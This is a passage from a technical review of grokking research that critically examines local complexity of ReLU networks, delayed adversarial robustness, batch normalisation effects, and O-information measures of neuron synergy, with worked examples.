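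| (1, 0); −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05, −0.15, −0.05, −0.05 | Yes | −0.03, −0.07, −0.05, −0.05 | No |
| (0, 1); −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.40, −0.60 | No | −0.50, −0.50, −0.48, −0.52 | No |
| (1, 1); −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.15, −0.05, 0.15, −0.05 | Yes | 0.07, 0.03, 0.07, 0.03 | No |

For the same network and input, the inequality gives a local complexity of 0 up to r = 0.05, 2 from there to r = 0.5, and 3 beyond that.

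The choice of directions matters too. If both directions are rotated by 45°, the neuron with weights (1, 1) is counted once r reaches about 0.035, and the one with weights (1, 0) only once r reaches about 0.071. At r = 0.06 the count is therefore 1 instead of 2. Averaging over many data points evens out this chance variation, but the average still depends on r.

Local complexity also counts boundaries rather than regions. The two boundaries cross at (0.5, −0.1), just outside the diamond at r = 0.1, so they divide it into three regions. If they crossed inside it, they would divide it into four, but local complexity would still be 2.

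With real images, the neighbourhood extends much less than r along a typical weight vector. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given weight vector. The best aligned of 25 random directions typically has only about 8% of its length along that vector. At r = 0.005, a first-layer neuron therefore usually counts only if its boundary lies within about 0.0004 of the image.

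*SplineCam* (2023) introduced an exact method, also called SplineCam, that computes every region boundary on a chosen two-dimensional slice of the input space. Humayun and colleagues used it to check their estimate on a three-layer network trained on MNIST for 100,000 steps. They compared the two at 20 points during training, each time in the neighborhoods of 500 training images. The exact number of regions and the estimated number of cuts followed a similar course, which supports using the estimate to track rises and falls but not as an absolute count.

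### Descent, ascent and second descent

Humayun and colleagues describe three phases in local complexity during training. It first falls, then rises around training and test points, generally until the network fits its training data. Finally, it falls again, often to a low level. The first fall depends on the initial weights and did not occur when they were unusually large, but the rise occurred in every setting tested.

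In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the ascent was sharper around training images than around test images, as expected if the network was bending its function to fit individual examples. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the training and test curves were almost indistinguishable.

During the second descent, local complexity also fell around random points in the input space, so the region boundaries had not simply spread into the space between the images. Humayun and colleagues located them by applying SplineCam to planes that pass through three training images. The plots show large regions around the images and a dense band of small ones along the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes. They call the regions' movement toward the decision boundary "region migration". In one network at step 95,381,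 two windows on the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

These pictures are the most direct evidence for region migration, because they don't require choosing r or P. But each shows only one plane in a 784-dimensional space. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), an overview of this approach, lists extending SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices as a problem for future research.

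The final arrangement makes sense for a classifier, whose output should be nearly constant around each example and change abruptly between classes. It therefore needs most of its region boundaries where the classes meet. Humayun and colleagues also note that the active neurons within a region form a single fixed circuit, so larger regions mean fewer distinct circuits near the data. They compare this reduction to the cleanup phase in modular addition.

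### Delayed robustness

In most of these networks, accuracy on the unaltered test set did not rise late, but accuracy did rise late on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Humayun and colleagues call this late rise delayed robustness. They attacked the test set throughout training with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that increases the loss while keeping the change to each pixel below a limit ε. They used limits from 0.03 to 0.20.

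| Network and data | r (P = 25) | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer fully connected network, 1,000 MNIST images | 0.005 | Robustness and the second descent both begin after about 10,000 of 100,000 steps |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.005 | Robustness begins after 10,000 steps and nearly equals test accuracy after 200,000 |
| ResNet18, Imagenette | 0.0001 | Robustness appears late, after a very high peak in local complexity |
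| GPT with 12 layers, Shakespeare text | 0.005 | Local complexity near training points is very high at step 197 and much lower by step 372,759 |
| Transformer, modular addition | 0.005 | Region migration happens during grokking |

ResNet18 is a widely used 18-layer image network, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of a large photograph collection. The GPT is a small language model that predicts the next character. Characters can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so the attack on the GPT alters the vectors that represent them.

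The main argument for local complexity is the range of networks in the table. The same procedure gave a similar curve for digits, photographs, text and modular addition, whereas Nanda and colleagues designed their measures for modular addition.

The claim in Humayun and colleagues' title that deep networks "always grok" depends on a wider meaning of the word, one that includes delayed robustness. Grokking normally means delayed generalisation to ordinary test data. Of their set-ups, only the modular-addition transformer and an MNIST network with initial weights eight times their normal size grokked in that sense, and *Two Speeds of Learning* considers the delayed generalisation produced by such large initial weights spurious. The evidence that local complexity tracks delayed generalisation is therefore much thinner than the evidence that it tracks delayed robustness. Humayun and colleagues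 say that the second descent always comes before either kind of late improvement. In the main MNIST run, however, they place the start of the descent and the start of the improvement at about the same step.

Humayun and colleagues also tested the networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, and found that robustness to it also rose during delayed generalisation. This addresses the concern that the robustness to projected gradient descent is an artefact of the attack. Projected gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it could miss a nearby adversarial example if the function has become almost flat around an image.

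In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) confirmed more broadly that local complexity falls as robustness rises. They used AutoAttack on a fully connected network, ResNet18, two image transformers, a small GPT and language models from the Pythia family. On images, AutoAttack included an attack that needs no gradients. They computed local complexity with P = 12 and r between 0.001 and 0.005.

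In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, local complexity fell relatively earlier in training than in the smaller experiments, where robustness began to rise long after accuracy had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the very large training set caused this, which fits the earlier finding that region migration happens earlier with more MNIST images, up to 60,000. The association between local complexity and robustness therefore extends to larger models more clearly than the delay in robustness does.

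### Batch normalisation removes the effect

Humayun and colleagues trained all the networks in the table without batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, because it largely eliminates the effects they were studying. Adding it to a convolutional network on CIFAR10 raised local complexity, removed the first descent and weakened the later one. Adversarial accuracy no longer rose late in training. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet, local complexity kept rising, with no sign of region migration.

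The reason is geometric. For each neuron, batch normalisation subtracts the mean m of the pre-activation z over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation s. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. A ReLU neuron therefore switches where γ(z − m)/s + β = 0, or

z = m − (β/γ)s.

At the start of training β is 0, so every boundary in the layer passes through the centre of the batch. Each boundary can move away later, but only by a multiple of the batch's spread. The neuron's ordinary bias has no effect, because it shifts z and m equally.

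*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works out this geometry for learned shifts and scales. Without batch normalisation, suitable biases can always push a layer's boundaries out of a small window around the data, leaving the window as a single region. With batch normalisation, the spread of the batch, the directions of the boundaries and the ratios β/γ guarantee a minimum number of regions, whatever the biases are. In the paper's networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, boundaries cut such windows more often with batch normalisation than without.

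They also counted regions exactly in two dimensions, where a window contains one region, plus one more for each cut and each point where cuts cross inside it. Most of the extra regions under batch normalisation came from these crossings, which local complexity ignores. So the measure probably understates how much batch normalisation complicates the function near the data.

This is a serious exception to "always". Humayun and colleagues write that modern, high-performing networks use batch normalisation almost universally. In many image networks, the second descent may therefore never come, and its absence is weak evidence about whether the network is learning. Transformers normally use layer normalisation instead, which rescales each example separately, and Fahradyan and colleagues found that it does not prevent delayed robustness.

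### Conflicting results on weight decay

The same paper gives three different accounts of weight decay. Its summary table reports that raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delays robustness in a fully connected network on MNIST. The main text describes a convolutional network on CIFAR10 in which weight decay delays or hastens region migration, depending on its strength. An appendix reports that increasing weight decay delays or removes the second descent. All three refer to the same figure, whose caption describes a network trained on MNIST.

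The effect of weight decay on region migration matters because weight decay is the best-known way to speed up ordinary grokking. If it delays migration, the two late transitions probably have different causes, whereas a common cause is more plausible if it brings migration forward. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) found that the late drop in local complexity appeared to come earlier with stronger weight decay in two-layer networks on MNIST. They used a different definition of local complexity, so their result does not settle whether weight decay delays migration or brings it forward.

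The other influences are more consistent. Deeper networks, wider networks, larger batches and more correctly labelled data all made migration or robustness happen earlier. More randomly labelled images had the opposite effect and lengthened the ascent. Since a network can only memorise random labels, this supports the view that boundaries stay near the data while the network still needs them to fit individual examples.

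### Tuned settings and smooth activations

*Two Speeds of Learning* objects that local complexity applies only to networks with piecewise-linear activations and is sensitive to settings that researchers must tune for each architecture.

The published experiments support the complaint about tuning. The radius was 0.005 in most of them, but 50 times smaller for ResNet18 on Imagenette. Humayun and colleagues reply that large and small neighbourhoods generally give similar curves. Their appendix includes an exception, in which the shallowest of a set of MNIST networks shows the second descent at a large radius but not at a small one. Some boundaries had evidently stayed very close to the training images. A researcher who tried only one radius could have concluded either that the boundaries had migrated or that they had not, depending on the radius.

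The levels are not comparable between networks either. Fahradyan and colleagues report values of about 12 for a small GPT, 48 for an image transformer and 2,483 for a Pythia model, all at r = 0.005. So no fixed value could serve as a threshold for robustness or generalisation.

The complaint about activations is correct in theory but overstated in practice. Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. A GeLU network strictly has no linear regions, but its neurons' pre-activations still change sign, so the count is possible. Humayun and colleagues computed it for fully connected GeLU networks with three to five layers, for the GPT and for the modular-addition transformer, and saw much the same dynamics as with ReLU.

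The meaning of local complexity is less clear in those cases. GeLU bends gradually, and at a pre-activation of 0.5 it still curves about three-quarters as strongly as at zero. With a small radius, a neuron at 0.5 adds nothing to the count, although it makes the function nonlinear there. In a GeLU network, local complexity therefore measures how many neurons change sign near the data, which is related to curvature but not equivalent to it.

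### Why do the boundaries move so late?

Humayun and colleagues explain why region boundaries should end up along the decision boundary, but they say they do not know why the boundaries move there so late in training. Without that explanation, nobody can use the ascent in local complexity to predict when the second descent will begin.

Fahradyan and colleagues propose a mechanism based on massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that grow to be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's input x to a neuron's boundary is

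|w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For the neuron in the example with weights (1, 1) and bias −0.4, the point (0.45, 0) is 0.035 from the boundary. If the first coordinate grows to 45, the distance becomes about 31.5. One very large value can thus carry an input far away from many boundaries at once. In a network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, the large value persists and has the same effect in later layers.

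Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large activation keeps a neighbourhood of any chosen size around the input free of region boundaries, but only if every neuron gives that activation enough weight. For example, a neuron with weights (0, 1) gives the first coordinate no weight, so its boundary can stay 0.5 away from the input however large that coordinate becomes. The proof does not cover attention or normalisation layers.

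They then tested the idea on trained networks by setting the largest activations to zero (four in the image transformer and the GPT, and six in Pythia). As a control, they zeroed the same number of random activations. The table gives local complexity, with accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Unchanged | Largest set to zero | Random ones set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | 47.6 (72%) | 62.0 (59%) | 47.2 (72%) |
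| GPT on Shakespeare | 11.7 (63%) | 43.1 (26%) | 11.6 (64%) |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 2,483 (41%) | 3,256 (21%) | 2,518 (41%) |

In the GPT, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59% to 2%. The control barely changed anything, which is good evidence that massive activations keep local complexity low in a trained network. The link to robustness is less certain, because removing them also badly damaged ordinary accuracy. Nobody removed them during training, so the experiment does not show that their growth determines when the second descent happens. Fahradyan and colleagues also do not know why these activations grow.

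### A theory of local complexity

Patel and Montúfar give local complexity a definition that is easier to analyse. Instead of a neighbourhood with a fixed radius, they add random noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly. They then ask how much boundary one should expect per unit of volume in a vanishingly small ball around x, and average the answer over the data. Their formula is

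LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x) ].

The sum runs over all neurons, and E is the average over data points and noise. The quantity zᵢ(x) is neuron i's summed input before the bias, and ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ is how fast it changes as x moves. The factor ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the neuron switches, so it is large when x is close to the boundary. The last factor is 1 if a path of active neurons connects neuron i to the output and 0 otherwise.

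This definition requires choosing σ instead of r, and unlike the corner count, it can change when weights shrink even if no boundary moves. Take a neuron with one input, weight 1 and threshold 0.5, and let x = 0.45 and σ = 0.05. Its contribution is about 4.8. Dividing the weight and the threshold by ten leaves the boundary at 0.5, so the corner count stays the same. But the contribution falls to about 0.8, because the same noise now scatters the boundary over a range ten times as wide. A drop in this version of local complexity can therefore come partly from smaller weights rather than from migration.

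The theory connects local complexity to robustness through the average steepness of the network's output over the data, which Patel and Montúfar call total variation. Suppose a network with one input has an output greater than γ at some point, and an adversarial example within distance ε makes the output negative. The output must then fall by more than γ between the two points. If the data density between them is at least c, the total variation must be greater than cγ. So a network whose total variation is below cγ has no such adversarial example.

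They then prove that, apart from correction terms, total variation is at most local complexity times a factor that depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change. So low local complexity implies a flat function, as long as this amplification does not grow. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights twice the usual size, local complexity and total variation both fell late in training while robustness rose. With the usual initial weights, local complexity fell and robustness rose as before, but total variation increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute the increase to greater amplification by the later layers. The inequality still holds in this case, but it does not explain why the network became more robust.

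Patel and Montúfar also relate local complexity to the rank of the network's representations. At each layer, they count the independent directions in which the layer's values can change when the input moves slightly, and they call the average of this count over the data the local rank. If the neurons' gradients are bounded, local complexity is at most proportional to the sum over layers of the square root of the local rank. A network that discards most directions of its input must therefore have few boundaries near the data. On an artificial task with 100 inputs and 2 outputs, the correlation between local complexity and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer and 0.99 in the fourth. On MNIST, the local rank followed a more complicated course, but it dropped at roughly the same time as local complexity.

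The most relevant result for grokking is a limit set by weight decay. Patel and Montúfar first prove that, for a network with L layers, local complexity is at most a constant times the L-th power of the size of its weights. They then borrow a result from Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), who showed in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that late in training the size of the weights grows in proportion to (log 1/λ)^(1/L), where λ is the strength of weight decay. Together these give

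LC ≤ K · log(1/λ)

for some constant K. Patel and Montúfar label this corollary informal, because the borrowed result requires a smooth network and a ReLU network has kinks. It also applies only to the late phase of training, after the weights have moved far from their initial values.

Even under those assumptions, the limit is loose. Raising λ a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, only halves it. Across training runs with different values of λ, the limit accounted for about 70% of the variance in final local complexity. It applies only to the level that local complexity eventually reaches and does not predict when the drop happens. The limit also becomes infinite as λ approaches zero, yet Humayun and colleagues observed region migration even though most of their experiments used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. The theory also does not yet connect local complexity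 to test accuracy. Patel and Montúfar expect networks with simpler regions to generalise better, but they leave a proof to future work.

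## The case for information shared among neurons: synergy and redundancy

Local complexity is a sum over individual neurons, and restricted loss is based on waves that a researcher has already identified. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, study how neurons combine. They argue that grokking happens when a group of neurons begins to jointly carry information that no single neuron in the group carries. This joint information is called synergy, and information that several neurons each carry is called redundancy. If they are right, a measure computed from single neurons or pairs will miss the change that matters. Their measures can be computed from the neurons' activity alone, without labels or knowledge of the algorithm.

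Modular addition makes the idea plausible. If a and b are independent and each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, neither alone reveals anything about a + b modulo 97, but together they determine it. The solution the network learns also seems to depend on groups of neurons, since the unwanted terms in He and colleagues' networks cancel only across many neurons.

### O-information

Clauw and colleagues use a quantity called O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced to measure the balance between redundancy and synergy. For n variables X₁, …, Xₙ it is

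Ω = (n − 2) H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)],

where H(X) is the joint entropy of all the variables and H(X₋ⱼ) is the joint entropy of all except Xⱼ. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does.

Three bits are enough to show both redundancy and synergy. In the first column below, all three bits are copies of one coin flip. In the second, two bits are separate coin flips and the third is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The third column has three separate coin flips.

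| | Three copies | Exclusive-or | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of any two | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy of all three | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ω | 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1 | 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 | 3 + 3(1 − 2) = 0 |

In the exclusive-or column, any two bits are independent and uniform, so a search through pairs would find no dependence. Modular addition is the same problem with more values. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bias in O-Information Estimation* that two independent, uniform variables and their sum modulo K have an O-information of −log K, the lowest possible for three variables with K values each. For K = 97, that is −6.6 bits.

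Ω is the net balance between redundancy and synergy, so a value of zero is ambiguous. For example, three copies of one bit combined with an unrelated exclusive-or triple have Ω = 0, as do six independent coin flips. Ω is also zero for any two variables, however they are related.

### From 250 neurons to two curves

Clauw and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97. They used 40% of the pairs, about 3,760, and five random seeds for each setting. At points during training they computed synergy and redundancy as follows:

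1. Record the output of each hidden neuron on the input pairs.
2. Sort the 250 neurons into ten groups with similar activity, using a standard clustering algorithm, so that ten variables remain.
3. Estimate the entropies in the formula for Ω with a method called a Gaussian copula.
4. Compute Ω for every subset of two to ten groups. The lowest value is the network's synergy and the highest is its redundancy.
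5. Reverse the sign of synergy and rescale both curves to run from 0 to 1.

The clustering makes the search feasible, since ten groups have only 1,013 subsets of two or more, whereas 250 neurons have about 10⁷⁵. But it groups neurons that behave alike, which removes much of the redundancy before it is measured. It also hides any synergy between neurons in the same group. Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may not fully capture the layer's structure. They do not say how they turn a group into a single variable, though averaging is the usual way. They also do not say whether the groups stay the same throughout training. If the membership changes, Ω can change because of the regrouping alone.

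The search is also biased towards larger subsets, which can reach more extreme values. The limits for n bits are −(n − 2) and n − 2, so the 45 pairs among the 1,013 subsets always have a true value of zero, while three bits can reach −1 and ten can reach −8. Picking the extremes from hundreds of estimates also favours those that chance errors have exaggerated. These errors are probably small with thousands of input pairs and only ten variables, but Clauw and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled or random data that would confirm this. Rescaling then removes the units, so the curves don't show how many bits of synergy a network has.

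### What a Gaussian copula can detect

The entropy estimates lose the most. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2017), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, developed the method for brain recordings. It replaces each value of a variable by its rank among the N samples, divides the rank by N + 1, and looks up the point on a standard normal curve that has this share of the curve to its left. Each variable then follows a bell curve, whatever its original distribution. If the variables are also jointly normal, their entropy has a simple formula,

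H = ½ log[(2πe)ᵏ |Σ|],

where k is the number of variables and |Σ| is the determinant of their covariance matrix. This avoids sorting the values into bins, which would take an impractical amount of data for ten variables at once.

In the formula for Ω the constants cancel. What remains depends only on R, the matrix of correlations between pairs of transformed variables:

Ω = ½ [(n − 2) log |R| − Σⱼ log |R₋ⱼ|].

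R₋ⱼ is the same matrix without variable j. This estimate can detect some synergy. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let X₃ be their sum plus standard normal noise. X₃ has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the other two, and the formula correctly gives −0.21 bits. But the estimate misses the synergy in modular addition. If the variables are a, b and their sum modulo 97, taken over all pairs (a, b) with tied values given the same rank, any two of them are independent. All the correlations are therefore zero, and the estimate is Ω = 0, while the true value is −6.6 bits.

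The Gaussian copula therefore misses the kind of synergy that makes modular addition hard. Clauw and colleagues hypothesise that grokking comes from collective interactions that pairwise metrics cannot quantify, yet every value they compute is a function of correlations between pairs of groups. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) states more generally that a single Gaussian copula captures dependencies only up to second order, and that higher-order ones need a richer model. *MCIR* (2026), which uses Gaussian copulas to explain model predictions, warns that the result only approximates the unrestricted mutual information when the dependence is not Gaussian.

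Ince and colleagues prove that their estimate of the information shared by two variables is never too high, apart from sampling error. But O-information subtracts some information terms from others, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

ReLU neurons output exactly zero on many inputs, and these tied values have no natural rank. A program that ranks ties by their position in the data could create spurious correlations between neurons. In an earlier paper, *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) avoided estimation problems with ReLU outputs by using each neuron's value before the ReLU. For the grokking experiments, they used the values after it.

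### Five phases

With low weight decay, Clauw and colleagues divide training into five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | – |
| Emergence | Rises quickly | Falls quickly | Test loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Small peak in test loss |
| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises quickly | – |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

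In their interpretation, the network first learns simple, overlapping features separately and then combines them. With little weight decay, the first combination fails and the network overfits. A second combination produces a general solution, and the network then removes connections it no longer needs. The size of the most synergistic subset fits this account, since it grows in both emergence phases and shrinks during divergence. But the names of the phases imply more than the data show, because the curves only show changes in an estimate of Ω. No separate experiment shows that the network is forming combinations of features or discarding them.

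Synergy rises twice before the phase in which test accuracy rises, which makes it promising as an early warning. However, Clauw and colleagues give no step counts for the phase boundaries, so we cannot tell from their account how long this lead is or how much it varies between the five seeds.

The paper gives the low weight decay as 0.01 where it first describes the runs, but as 0.1 in the caption of the plot for the same runs and throughout the later discussion, so 0.1 is more likely. At the runs' step size of 0.03, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks every weight by 0.3% per step, while 0.01 shrinks it by 0.03%. The weights in Nanda and colleagues' networks shrank by 0.1% per step, so the "low" weight decay could be three times stronger than theirs or about three times weaker.

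Raising weight decay to 2.0 shortened the delay before generalisation and made the rise in test accuracy sharper. The first emergence phase had a higher synergy peak and a larger synergistic subset, and decoupling followed it without divergence or a second emergence. Synergy and redundancy barely changed after the test loss settled.

In another set of runs, Clauw and colleagues used no weight decay, multiplied the initial weights by α = 8, and held the overall size of the weights constant during training. These runs also went directly into an emergence phase, but the two curves no longer moved together. Redundancy dropped quickly at first, and synergy rose only later. Because the overall size of the weights was held constant, it could not have caused the change in these runs. The different timing also means that the exchange of redundancy for synergy has no fixed form that an observer could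 look for in a new network.

### The early synergy peak

Clauw and colleagues also propose that a small peak in synergy early in training indicates whether a network will grok at all. They compared seven settings:

| Setting | Grokked? | Synergy early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | Yes | Peak |
| Weight decay 2 | Yes | Peak |
| Weight decay 10 | No | Lower |
| Weight decay 50 | No | Lower |
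| α = 8, no weight decay | Yes | Peak |
| α = 1, no weight decay | No | Drops quickly and does not recover |
| α = 50, no weight decay | No | Drops quickly and does not recover |

The captions give the last value of α as 50, and the text gives it as 5.

The pattern is consistent, but some of the failures were easy to foresee. If the step size was still 0.03, a weight decay of 10 removed 30% of every weight at each step, and a weight decay of 50 subtracted one and a half times each weight, reversing its sign and halving its size. Low synergy in such a network may only mean that it can hardly learn anything. It is harder and more useful to tell whether a network that has memorised its training data will ever generalise. The run with α = 1 is the most natural candidate for a network that memorises but never generalises.

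Clauw and colleagues did not test the prediction statistically. They say it needs such tests and a wider variety of models. Even if it holds up, it concerns only whether grokking will happen, not when.

### Training the synergistic neurons alone

Clauw and colleagues tested whether synergistic neurons cause generalisation by taking the most synergistic sub-network from an emergence phase, setting all other neurons to zero and training what remained. They compared its test accuracy with that of the full network and of the inverse sub-network, which contains the neurons left out.

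With weight decay 2.0, the synergistic sub-network grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With α = 8, the two took about equally long. With low weight decay, the sub-network taken from the delayed emergence phase performed about as well as the full network, though its test accuracy rose less suddenly.

These results would be good evidence if the inverse sub-networks had done much worse. Clauw and colleagues concede that the contrast was "not that large" in the networks with a direct emergence phase. They suggest that better clustering might identify the right neurons. Another possible explanation is that addition modulo 97 needs fewer than 250 neurons, so almost any sizeable part of the layer can learn it. Testing random sub-networks of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. It also does not say whether the sub-networks restarted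 from their initial weights or continued from their weights in the emergence phase. If they continued, the head start alone could explain the faster grokking.

The 2022 paper had a better control. Clauw and colleagues trained 20 networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They retrained only the most synergistic neurons of each layer from their initial weights, then did the same with random neurons and with neurons that were individually informative about the labels. The synergistic neurons lost the least accuracy, and the individually informative ones did about as well as random ones. This supports the view that groups of neurons matter, although these networks did not grok.

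The earlier study included the labels among the variables when it computed Ω, but the grokking study did not. Leaving out the labels makes the measure easier to apply, but groups of neurons can be synergistic in ways unrelated to the answer.

Clauw and colleagues call their work preliminary. They want to repeat it on transformers, sparse parities and images, and they note that the optimiser may have influenced the results. They also propose a more direct experiment, switching off synergistic sub-networks at random during training to see whether grokking still occurs.

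### Entropy computed from a matrix

An earlier attempt to apply information theory to grokking avoids estimating probabilities altogether. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, compute entropy from the similarities between a network's outputs on different examples. They scale each output vector to length 1 and put the inner products of all n vectors into an n × n matrix G. The eigenvalues of G/n, written λᵢ, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities:

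H(G) = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ.

If all the outputs point in the same direction, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they point in ten perpendicular directions, one for each of ten equally common classes, ten eigenvalues are 1/10 and the entropy is log 10, or 2.3 nats. This entropy is related to the spectral entropies used to measure compression.

The matrix mutual information between two layers with matrices G₁ and G₂ is H(G₁) + H(G₂) − H(G₁ ⊙ G₂), where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Tan and Huang apply it to the first layer and the output. The measure compares two whole layers, and Clauw and colleagues object that such pairwise measures do not quantify interactions among several neurons.

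Tan and Huang add random noise to the training inputs before computing entropy or mutual information, because they believe that robustness to small changes explains grokking. They tested the perturbed measures on a three-layer MNIST network and on the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. On both tasks, perturbed entropy and perturbed mutual information changed sharply when test accuracy rose quickly. The weight norm had usually begun to fall earlier, which Tan and Huang count against it because they want a measure that correlates closely with grokking. For early warning, the weight norm is the better measure because it usually changes first.

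They propose predicting grokking from the absolute difference between each measure with and without noise. They hypothesize that a network will grok if these differences are very small, or fall sharply, before training accuracy reaches 100%. Both patterns appeared, the first on MNIST, where the differences were very small throughout, and the second on modular addition, where they went through a phase of steady decline. However, a rule that accepts either pattern and sets no threshold is hard to refute, and the network grokked on both tasks.

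They also prove that a robust network must have small differences. For a variant of the entropy that is easier to analyse, the difference is at most eight times the total distance that the noise moves the normalised outputs. This bound is weak in practice because the entropy of a batch of 200 examples cannot exceed log 200, about 5.3 nats, so the bound is informative only if the outputs move by less than about 0.003 on average. A small difference also does not prove robustness. If the noise rotated all outputs by the same angle, their inner products would stay the same and the difference would be zero.

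The better evidence for their view is that adding noise to the inputs during training made both networks generalise sooner. This supports a connection between robustness and generalisation, but does not test whether the entropy differences can predict grokking.

### Emergence as synergy about a target

Clauw and colleagues call grokking an emergent phase transition, but "emergent" has several meanings in AI research. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Rosas also led the work that introduced O-information.

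Their framework, partial information decomposition, divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Here I is mutual information, the information that the sources share with the target. If Y is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, the whole bit is synergistic. Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations for four unknowns and researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy or synergy. Suppose Y is 1 only if both coin flips are 1. The two sources together provide 0.81 bits about Y, and each alone provides 0.31. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts that the sources provide alone, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas work through in an appendix, gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

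The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources. For larger systems, Riedl and Rosas accept O-information as a summary but warn that it merges synergy and redundancy into one number. They advise reporting the total strength of the dependence next to it, since a lower Ω can mean more synergy or just less redundancy.

By Riedl and Rosas's criterion, the grokking results of Clauw and colleagues do not yet establish emergence, because the calculation leaves out the labels. Riedl and Rosas also ask researchers to test their software on cases with known answers, including exclusive-or. A Gaussian copula fails on exclusive-or because the three bits have no pairwise correlations.

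Riedl and Rosas mostly refer to Gehlen and colleagues on bias in O-information itself, and recommend comparing each result with random data of the same size. Gehlen and colleagues simulated three variables with K possible values each. When there were fewer samples than the K³ possible combinations, independent variables appeared strongly synergistic. With K = 50 and 10,000 samples, the estimate was about −3.1 bits instead of zero, more than halfway to the minimum of −5.6. A limited sample misses many of the rarer combinations, so the joint entropy of all three variables is underestimated, which lowers Ω and looks like synergy. Truly synergistic variables looked less synergistic than they were. These figures do not apply directly to the grokking study, which did not bin its data, but they would apply to anyone who replaced the Gaussian copula with simple counts.

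### Which way does the balance shift?

Riedl and Rosas also predict that a network that groks will learn redundant information first, because it gives each weight a clear gradient, whereas synergistic information gives almost no gradient until many weights are coordinated. They therefore expect O-information in the hidden layer to change from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and they expect a training penalty on synergy to delay the jump. A smooth drift in O-information that follows training accuracy would be evidence against their prediction.

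They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but the findings match only loosely. The network exchanged redundancy for synergy in the emergence phase. In the decoupling phase, when test accuracy rose, synergy fell and redundancy increased. The published curves also can't show whether O-information changed sign, because they plot the two extremes among the subsets separately and on a rescaled axis.

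The closest other experiment found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025), Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues trained a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to sort small images of dresses, sneakers and bags. They computed O-information among the three class scores with a method that does not assume a Gaussian copula. O-information started strongly negative and jumped to a positive peak after eight or nine passes over the model, which is when they say grokking occurred. It stayed negative in a second model, which overfitted satellite data.

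Two features of that study limit the comparison. The scores are outputs, and three outputs that agree on the answer can be redundant even if the hidden neurons that produce them are synergistic. The grokking was also incomplete, since training accuracy levelled off near 70% and test accuracy on bags was below 10%. Pomarico and colleagues report a moderate peak in O-information one pass before the jump, but it also appeared in the overfitted model, so it did not indicate which model would generalise.

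## The case for compression: description length, rank and the learning coefficient

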